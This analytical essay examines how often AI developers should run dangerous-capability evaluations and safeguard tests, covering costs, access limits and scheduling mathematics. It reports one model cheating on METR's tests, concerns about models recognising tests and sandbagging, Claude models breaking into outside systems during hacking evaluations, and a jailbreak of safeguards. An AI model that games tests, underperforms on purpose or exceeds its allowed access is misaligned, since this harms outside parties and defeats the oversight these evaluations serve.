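A developer that accepted both the argument and the reply would no longer run large campaigns to show that its models are below a threshold it already assumes they have crossed. It would keep a few automated tests to follow the trend, and run a large campaign when a model came near a threshold for which it did not yet have safeguards in place. It would start earlier if those safeguards were expensive or slow to build. Judging by OpenAI's seven months between High and Critical in cybersecurity, that might mean one or two campaigns a year in a fast-moving field.

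Developers would test safeguards much more often, because safeguards can fail even when capabilities have barely changed, as SecureBio found with the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. They should test safeguards before each release and after any significant change to the filters or to who is exempt from them. At Anthropic's pace of releases, that is at least ten rounds a year. Between rounds, they could rely on a permanent bounty, as Anthropic does, and on regular checks that the filters are switched on wherever they should be.

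Developers would still need to schedule larger attacks on the safeguards, in which outside experts have several weeks to work. Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. Until its testers are that good, a developer that relied on them alone would probably miss weaknesses that outsiders could find.

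## Whether small checks can tell when a large campaign is due

Even a developer that spends most of its effort on safeguards needs a way to notice that a model is approaching the next threshold. It usually uses a routine check to decide whether to start a campaign. Anthropic's old fourfold rule, OpenAI's scalable evaluations and the light tests in the EU Code all work this way, so they all fail if the check misses a model that has become dangerous.

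### A worked example

A check's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models on which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other models on which it raises one. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints a year that it could evaluate, and one of them crosses a capability threshold. The check catches 80% of crossings and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other checkpoints. On average, it will start 2.7 campaigns a year, 0.8 from the crossing and 1.9 from the other 19 checkpoints, compared with 20 if the developer ran a campaign for every checkpoint. However, it has a one-in-five chance of missing the crossing.

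Before the check, each checkpoint has a 5% chance of being the dangerous one. A quiet result lowers that to about 1.2%, and an alarm raises it to about 30%, so a cautious developer should expect seven in ten campaigns to find nothing. The developer could also make the alarm more sensitive. If the check then caught the dangerous checkpoint 95% of the time but raised false alarms on 40% of the others, the developer would run about 8.6 campaigns a year.

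If the dangerous ability persists, the developer has another chance to catch it at the next checkpoint, about 18 days later. If each check has a 20% chance of missing the ability and the errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. But a check may miss the ability because it contains no task that requires it, and the second check will then miss it too. If this explains every miss, the miss rate stays at 20%. If it explains half of the misses and the rest are due to chance, a second check lowers the miss rate to about 11%, and no number of repeats can lower it below 10%.

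The 80% is invented, and developers could not easily replace it with a real figure. If a check had caught four of five known crossings, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 28% to 99%. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts, and that there may not be enough generations of models to build one before models become dangerous. It also notes that a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the skill being tested. Otherwise, a model could fail every check and still cause the same harm by another route.

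### Biology questions and laboratory work

The best comparison between cheap tests and an expensive one comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial lasted eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

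The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. People with models were also more likely to reach each of 21 intermediate steps, out of 22 tracked.

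Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

Benchmark results at the time were more alarming. Frontier models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on such tests. One of them, Claude Opus 4, had improved people's scores 2.53-fold in Anthropic's trial of written plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar contrast with laboratory work, as models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's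 headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without.

The laboratory trial suggests several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. When participants assembled DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

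If a developer had used those benchmarks as its check, the results would have raised an alarm, and the trial would then have found no clear effect. The alarm may have been false, but the trial was too weak to prove it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the much lower rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For a benefit of that size, the main comparison was less than half as sensitive as the imaginary check in the worked example, so even a campaign that takes months can miss a real effect.

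### Better tools and more attempts

A quick check can also miss an ability because nobody has put enough work into elicitation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. The model solved around 33% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 62.2% when it used the best public scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier work by METR in which elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some agent tasks.

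More computation can also have a large effect, but how large depends on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI Security Institute, let models work far longer than usual and submit answers repeatedly. They measured computation in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain |
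|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

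The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The hacking results are more worrying for anyone who relies on a quick check, because all ten models were still improving on 71 hacking challenges when they reached a limit of 50 million tokens. Even that very high limit was too low to measure their full ability.

Newer models also made better use of large budgets, so testing every model on the same small budget may hide much of the progress between them. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets. A developer could at least check how much the score rose over the second half of the budget. If it was still rising at the end, the final score is an underestimate.

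On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when it did not. Hackers usually get such feedback, because they can see whether they have broken in, so a hacking check that allows one attempt without feedback is a poor imitation of an attack.

Since extra elicitation can never rule out a hidden ability, the developer has to decide where to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes putting in more effort than an attacker would as probably too conservative. For routine checks, a compromise that takes less work is to elicit thoroughly during a campaign, record how many points this added, and add a similar allowance to the scores from later checks. Because newer models gain more from large budgets, the developer should increase the allowance with each generation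 until it measures the gain again in the next campaign.

### Comparing models and measuring a level

Small checks are also noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 15 customer-service tasks with identical settings, and the model scored 73.3% and then 86.7%. If a developer had planned to start a large campaign at 80%, only the second run would have triggered it. Changing only the scaffold moved another model's score by 26.7 points. Adding tasks reduces the noise, but it does not correct for a poor scaffold. For a score near 75%, the standard error is about 11 points with 15 tasks and 3 points with 200.

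Ranking two models is easier than measuring exactly how good either one is. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, cut eight agent benchmarks down to subsets of their tasks and compared the results with those from the full versions. The subsets ranked agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96, but predicted the actual scores less reliably. The share of variation they explained fell from 90% to 54% in the hardest setting. This favours a rule that compares a new model with the last one to go through a campaign, as Anthropic's did, over one based on whether a model has reached a fixed level.

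Even the ranking can depend on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between the rankings from different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a benchmark of computational research, with wide margins of error. This does not contradict Ndzomga, who asked whether a short test gives the same ranking as the long test it comes from. A short test can do so even if the long test would rank the models differently under another scaffold. A developer should therefore compare its models under several scaffolds.

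Ndzomga saved effort by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This is sensible for a leaderboard but risky for a safety check, because it discards tasks that no model has solved, and a new dangerous ability may first show up on those tasks. The developer should keep some of them in the check even though most models will fail them. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark at major capability transitions, but a developer may not recognise such a transition if its short test leaves out the hardest tasks.

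### Forecasting from smaller models and past trends

Developers would have more time to prepare a campaign if they could predict a large model's abilities from a small one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that other researchers had used to study such predictions. As models got better at predicting text, their performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On others, it fluctuated, got worse or jumped. The jumps matter most for deciding when to run a campaign, because small models show little sign of them.

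The usefulness of a forecast also depends on the gap in training computation between the smaller and larger models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's training computation. A developer that runs a check at every fourfold increase in computation is well within that range. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that a model's error in predicting text corresponds closely to its ability only while the training data stay the same. Developers often change their data, which could change a model's skill at biology or hacking without much effect on its overall error in predicting text.

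Scores from early in training have similar limits. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models' test scores before and after fine-tuning on examples of good answers. On one test of common sense, the scores correlated at 0.99. On a test of logical inference, the correlation was −0.34 for very small models and 0.53 for models about four times larger. All these models were tiny by frontier standards, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, a developer would need to check for each test whether early scores predict later ones.

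Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast scores from the trend in earlier models. When they tested six methods on past data, the typical error ranged from about 8 to 20 percentage points. They then used one of the better methods to predict the best scores in January 2026, both for a simple scaffold and for the best available one. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, are a check on those predictions. The software company Vellum reported the model's software score from Anthropic's system card, and *Section 3*, an online summary of a later Anthropic card, gives the model's hacking score.

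| Test | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 89% |

The software forecast was about right, but the hacking forecast was already at least 23 points too low two months before its target date. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, though the full benchmark has 40, so the comparison is not exact. The forecasters had warned that their method might be too conservative and that nobody had yet put much effort into eliciting hacking ability. This may explain the error, but a developer that scheduled its hacking campaign by this forecast would have started too late.

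### Tests that a model recognises or cheats on

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it. This blind spot would be especially damaging because repeating the check would not help, as the model could recognise the next one too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it observed that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment. METR did not report that the model had hidden any abilities. But it warned that if future models misbehaved much less, testers might struggle to tell whether the models had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR believes that testers need deep access to the developer's internal systems to settle that question.

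GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating to raise its score. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

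| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these time-horizon figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is about 24 times as long as the lowest. A developer that started a campaign whenever the time horizon doubled could therefore have justified running a campaign or not running one by choosing how to score the same attempts.

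METR relied instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reached a compatible conclusion, treating the model as High in cybersecurity and biology but not in AI self-improvement. These judgements may be right, but the measurement that was supposed to inform them had failed. The cheating was also evidence of the model's abilities, since finding a way around a test can require some hacking skill, and subtracting it from the score without further action would have discarded that evidence.

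### When a quiet result is good enough

A developer should require stronger evidence from a small check to skip a large campaign than to run one, because an unnecessary campaign only wastes a few weeks of work. How much stronger depends on how far the model is from the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum argues that modest improvements may not require a deeper assessment when a model is so far below a threshold that even a large measurement error would not bring it close. Near the threshold, a small rise in the score could be important. A better scaffold can add almost 30 points, so a model ten points below the alarm level is still close to it.

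Comparing a new model with one that recently went through a campaign is enough to justify postponing the next campaign, under fairly strict conditions. The developer needs to remove both models' refusals and test them with several scaffolds and the same generous budgets. The test should have a few hundred tasks, including some very hard ones, and scores should level off before the budget runs out. The new model's training should also differ only modestly from the old one's. Many minor releases could meet these conditions.

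Low scores on biology questions can justify postponing a trial with novices, because a model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. The evidence so far also suggests that scores on such questions overstate how much models help novices. This check is useful mainly to developers behind the frontier, since the strongest models already score higher than experts. Their high scores are a reason to adopt precautions or run a trial, but cannot show how much a novice would benefit.

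Other checks can justify starting a campaign but not skipping one. They include hacking tests with a small fixed budget, results from early checkpoints, and forecasts from small models or past trends. If one of them indicates a dangerous ability, the developer should investigate. A check may also find nothing even if the model has the ability, because of the budget, the stage of training or the forecasting method. Time horizons also belong in this group once a model can complete most of the longest tasks in the test.

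A developer should treat frequent cheating, and signs that a model is changing its behaviour because it has recognised a test, as warnings whatever the score. The Frontier Model Forum adds unexpectedly poor performance, which may mean that the test is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming. If a reasonable change in the scoring rule would reverse the decision, the developer should start the campaign.

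Developers can also find out what the current small check misses before another model crosses a threshold. They can run it, with the alarm level fixed in advance, on old models they have kept that earlier campaigns placed above a threshold. If the check misses even one of these models, the developer should not use it to postpone a campaign.

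## What campaigns cost, and what cadence developers have kept

A developer that cannot safely postpone a campaign needs money, calendar time, expert staff and access to the model. More of one often does not make up for a shortage of another. An extra million dollars, for example, would not have helped SecureBio much when it had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra.

### Money and computing

Building a hard test can cost more than running it. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that EquiStamp, an outside evaluation company, had a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws to do this responsibly. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North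 Korean governments bid up the prices. A set of 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million and lose its value as the flaws became public.

One AI company told Canal that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. That would save money, but it would mean running a hacking model against other people's software and systems.

Routine checks of whether a model has reached last year's level are getting cheaper, but campaigns to find the limits of the newest model are getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about five- to tenfold a year. The price of running frontier models had risen three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned at greater length.

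If a model uses the full 50 million tokens on each of the 71 hacking challenges in the previous section, a single pass takes 3.55 billion tokens. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, one pass costs about $18,000 and ten passes cost about $180,000. If costs rose at the rates in *The Price of Progress*, ten passes would cost between $530,000 and $3.2 million a year later. A developer can run its own model at cost, but outside evaluators often depend on free credits, such as the $400,000 worth that METR's team used in its investigation at OpenAI.

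Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish what their benchmark runs cost. Including these costs in system cards would also help readers judge whether a developer had spent enough on a test for a low score to be reassuring.

### Expert staff and calendar time

The amount of human work varies widely across the four examples in the table. The hours are estimates that assume full attendance at every session for the laboratory trial and ordinary working weeks for Apollo Research.

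| Work | People | Duration | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's manual probing of GPT-5.5 | 3 biologists | Within 8 days of access | About 22 |
| Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 | 16 in each of two scenarios | 16 hours per task | 512 |
| Apollo Research's embedded assessment at OpenAI | 6 evaluators | 4 months | About 4,000 |
| Laboratory trial with novices, 2025 | 153 participants | 8 weeks | Up to 23,868 |

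The laboratory trial took over a thousand times as many hours as SecureBio's manual probing, but its participants were novices, who are much easier to recruit than virologists. The trial's main constraint was calendar time. Recruiting twice as many people would have made the result more precise, but each participant would still have needed weeks to learn to grow cells and produce a virus. The sessions alone lasted longer than the five weeks between Anthropic's releases.

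Expert probing can be done in a few days, but few people can do it. SecureBio's three biologists had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, and a developer that wants ten such people within a week may not find them, whatever it offers to pay.

### Access to the model

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, so they hit its usage cap before they can run a large test. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

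The version of the model that testers receive matters as much as the time they have to test it. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the model's biological content filters, but its training still made it refuse some requests. It fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at a task on evading DNA screening. It also refused so often on most of a protein-design test that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the results.

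For the next model, OpenAI also gave the testers a variant without trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, this variant set a new record on the DNA-screening task and reliably found a known way around one commercial screening method, although an attacker would find the workaround inconvenient. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task. More hours with that version would have taught the testers little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

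Outside evaluators have little power to demand better terms. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on their good side. He thought this explained the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks. More funding could help with the cost of benchmarks, but it would not oblige a company to provide its model sooner.

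On this evidence, different tests run short of different things:

| Test | What usually runs out first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Biology question sets by outsiders | Model access | The tests already exist, but usage caps and refusals limit them |
| Long hacking tasks | Money for computing | Scores keep rising with more tokens and attempts |
| Hacking tasks with unpublished flaws | Money for the flaws | Each one can cost up to $100,000 |
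| Expert probing | Expert staff | Few people have the necessary laboratory or hacking experience |
| Uplift trial in a laboratory | Calendar time | Participants need weeks to do the work |
| Outside test of final safeguards | Model access | The final version often arrives just before release |

### OpenAI's releases and SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested four of OpenAI's leading models before their release in 2026, so the time between releases can be compared with the time SecureBio had for testing.

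| Model | Release | Time since the model above | SecureBio's access | SecureBio's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | – | 8 days | Four question sets, one refusal test, two agent tests, manual probing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, limited | About 2 months | Several checkpoints | Four question sets, three agent tests, manual probing; refusal test after release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, limited | 69 days | 6 days, including a weekend | Reduced scope |
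| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 days | 18 days | Five question sets, two agent tests, one refusal test, manual probing |

The last two intervals between releases were nearly equal, but SecureBio had three times as long to test GPT-6.2 Astra as GPT-6 Astra. The pace of releases therefore can't fully explain the short test in September. Either OpenAI had no suitable version ready sooner, or it had one and didn't share it. SecureBio's most recent testing window was its longest, though Kasten expects windows to get shorter and may be right.

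SecureBio ran new tests on all four models. Anthropic released models more often and relied more on earlier campaigns, as it did for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, although Mythos 5.2 had its own expert biology exercise. Reusing results is a sensible way to save scarce expert time if the comparison between the models holds for dangerous skills as well as general ability.

### Shortened tests and missing reports

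In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that testers had six months to test GPT-4 but only days to test OpenAI's o3. People involved complained that testing had become less thorough and had too few resources. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

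Heidecke's point was reasonable, since a team that already has automated tests needs less time than one that has to invent them. But automation doesn't address another complaint in the report. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for misuse, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI said that no standard required this fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

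A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then changed before release. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That answer is reasonable for tests of what a model knows, but weaker for tests of what it refuses, as SecureBio's experience with the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra later showed.

Government testers had the same problem in 2026. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. But the Institute couldn't properly test that version, so although OpenAI may well have fixed the flaw, the public had to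 rely on the company's word.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model, at first just to trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best performers on the test refuse over 90%. The late result was less dangerous than it would have been after a public launch. Still, a refusal test is among the cheapest parts of a campaign, and finishing it earlier would have given OpenAI a chance to fix the safeguards before the limited release.

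Reports can also need correction after a launch. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its alignment section six days later. The company clarified which evaluations it had built after training and added that seeing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. The corrections were useful, but customers who read the card on the first day had a less cautious account.

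The most complete omission was by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the report for DeepSeek's V3.2 model. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But anyone could download it and remove its safeguards, so DeepSeek could not have recalled it if a later test had shown it was dangerous.

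On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to embed evaluators at the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Apollo's six people will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

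Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. The four-month visit is still much longer than the six days METR's team had in the summer.

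OpenAI has also reported that safety reviews slow its releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to customers. The company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. This is OpenAI's own account, but withholding a finished model is stronger evidence of commitment than a policy statement.

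### How safety policies score on frequency

Some of this shortfall was predictable, because many developers promise little in their written policies about when they will test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

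For full marks on the criterion on evaluation frequency, a developer must commit to repeating its evaluations with the strongest elicitation it can manage. It must set the frequency by both time, such as every six months, and growth in effective compute, and give clear reasons for its choice.

| Developer | Score for evaluation frequency |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% |
| Naver | 90% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
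| G42 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% |

Six of the twelve, including OpenAI, scored zero. Google DeepMind received 10% because it showed an intention to test often but did not say how often. Its policy tied frequency to a safety buffer without describing the buffer or how it would determine the dates. It also promised to reassess models that gained important new capabilities, but Stelling and colleagues wanted testing at regular intervals, because by the time a developer notices a jump in capability, the jump may be too large for its safeguards.

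That objection is sound, but the criterion also reflects a particular view of how testing should work. A developer that ran a strong campaign before every release, without a fixed interval or compute multiple, would score badly even if it tested more often than Naver. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. OpenAI's zero is therefore evidence that outsiders couldn't hold the company to a testing frequency, but only weakly indicates how often it ran tests.

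Anthropic scored 100% for its combination of compute and calendar conditions, but dropped that combination in February 2026. Google DeepMind had already dropped its own early intervals. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the limits of what is possible don't fully explain the low scores.

### When an evaluation causes harm

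More testing also creates more chances for a test to go wrong. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations.

The models were running in test environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. According to the instructions, the environments had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. One model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

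Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said on 31 August that outside evaluations had resumed under new conditions, so the halt lasted at most 39 days, slightly longer than the average time between the company's releases in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. One faulty test environment can therefore delay other evaluations and model training.

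The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment after finding the overlooked records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

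In the July search, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Multiplying that rate by the number of runs in a planned campaign would give an unreliable estimate, because four of the six runs were repeats of one test and attacked the same company, and all six depended on an open connection. A thousand more runs in a properly sealed environment add little danger to outsiders, while every run in an open one gives the model another chance to attack somebody. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many environments a developer uses without checking them.

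Anthropic's new conditions for outside testers are mostly checks of this kind. By default, the environment has no internet access. Before the evaluation, testers ask the model to try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. They also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it, which can take them out of bounds. This matters because a good check should include hard tasks, and tasks that no model has solved can be valuable.

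Testers also need to watch the runs as they happen. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the old incidents, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package attack because it classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That improvement is large but still far from enough to justify relaxing containment.

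Checking an environment takes about the same amount of work whether a developer runs ten tests in it or a thousand, while each run adds to the work of live monitoring. Adding runs in environments that testers have already checked is therefore less work and safer than adding many new environments. New environments are still necessary because the old ones cover only some of the ways a model could be dangerous. But a team that can properly check and monitor 20 environments should not run 200 just because it has enough computing power.

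## How to divide a fixed testing budget over time

With $10 million a year for testing, a developer could run ten campaigns at $1 million each or two at $5 million. Engineers face a similar choice with backup generators, which can break while idle without anyone noticing. Each test costs money, but a long gap between tests may leave a hospital with a broken generator. The same mathematics helps in deciding how often to test for dangerous capabilities. The dollar amounts below are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

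### The best interval between campaigns

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives the standard model, which builds on work by Barlow and Proschan in the 1960s. A machine fails at a random time, and nobody knows until the next check. Each check costs the owner a fixed amount, and so does each day between the failure and its discovery.

For AI, the equivalent of a failure is a crossing, in which a model passes a capability threshold without the safeguards it then needs. Let c be the cost of a campaign, r the number of crossings a year, h the expected harm per year of an undetected crossing, and T the number of years between campaigns. Campaigns then cost c/T a year. A crossing can happen at any point between two campaigns, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, and the yearly harm is rhT/2. The total yearly cost is

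c/T + rhT/2

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(rh))

Suppose a campaign costs $2 million, there is one crossing a year, and an undetected crossing causes $100 million of expected harm a year (for example, through a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack). The best interval between campaigns is then 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, in which Anthropic makes roughly two releases. The developer would spend $10 million a year on campaigns and expect another $10 million a year of harm from crossings discovered late.

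Small mistakes in the interval add little to the total. Running campaigns either every five weeks or every twenty would raise it from $20 million to $25 million. Harm is the hardest quantity to estimate, but an estimate four times too high or too low changes the interval only by a factor of two.

Much larger errors do matter. If the expected harm were $10 billion a year, the best interval would be about a week, but Anthropic used to allow a month for a single campaign. No schedule of campaigns would be enough at those stakes, so the developer would need a safety buffer, or safeguards already working when the crossing happened.

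The textbook model also assumes that a check takes no time. If a campaign takes a month, every discovery comes a month later, which adds about $8 million a year to the cost in this example, regardless of the interval between campaigns. Finishing each campaign two weeks sooner would save nearly $4 million a year, so faster reporting may be a better use of money than more campaigns.

The calculation also assumes that evaluations do no damage, but several hacking evaluations did in 2026. If each campaign had a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident, its expected cost would rise from $2 million to $3 million, and the best interval between campaigns would lengthen from about ten weeks to nearly thirteen.

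### When progress speeds up

If progress becomes four times as fast and crossings four times as common, the best interval halves, from about ten weeks to five. This is between the intervals implied by two of the main views on when to run campaigns. A fixed calendar would keep the interval at ten weeks, while a trigger based on a fixed rise in capability would cut it to two and a half.

In the example, the calendar would cost $50 million a year because it allows too much harm between campaigns. The capability trigger would cost the same because it requires too many campaigns, while the five-week interval would cost $40 million. But if faster progress also made each undetected crossing four times as harmful, the trigger would give the right interval. The trigger is therefore easier to defend where dangers grow quickly after a crossing than where each crossing adds a fairly stable risk.

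The rate of crossings can also change gradually. For this case, Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, derived a schedule whose number of checks per year rises with the square root of the current failure rate. The textbook calculates exact times for a machine whose failure rate grows steadily. The first check comes after 206 units of time, and the next four follow at gaps of 102, 85, 75 and 69. A developer could similarly wait fairly long after a campaign that placed its models far below a threshold, then shorten the gaps as new models approached it.

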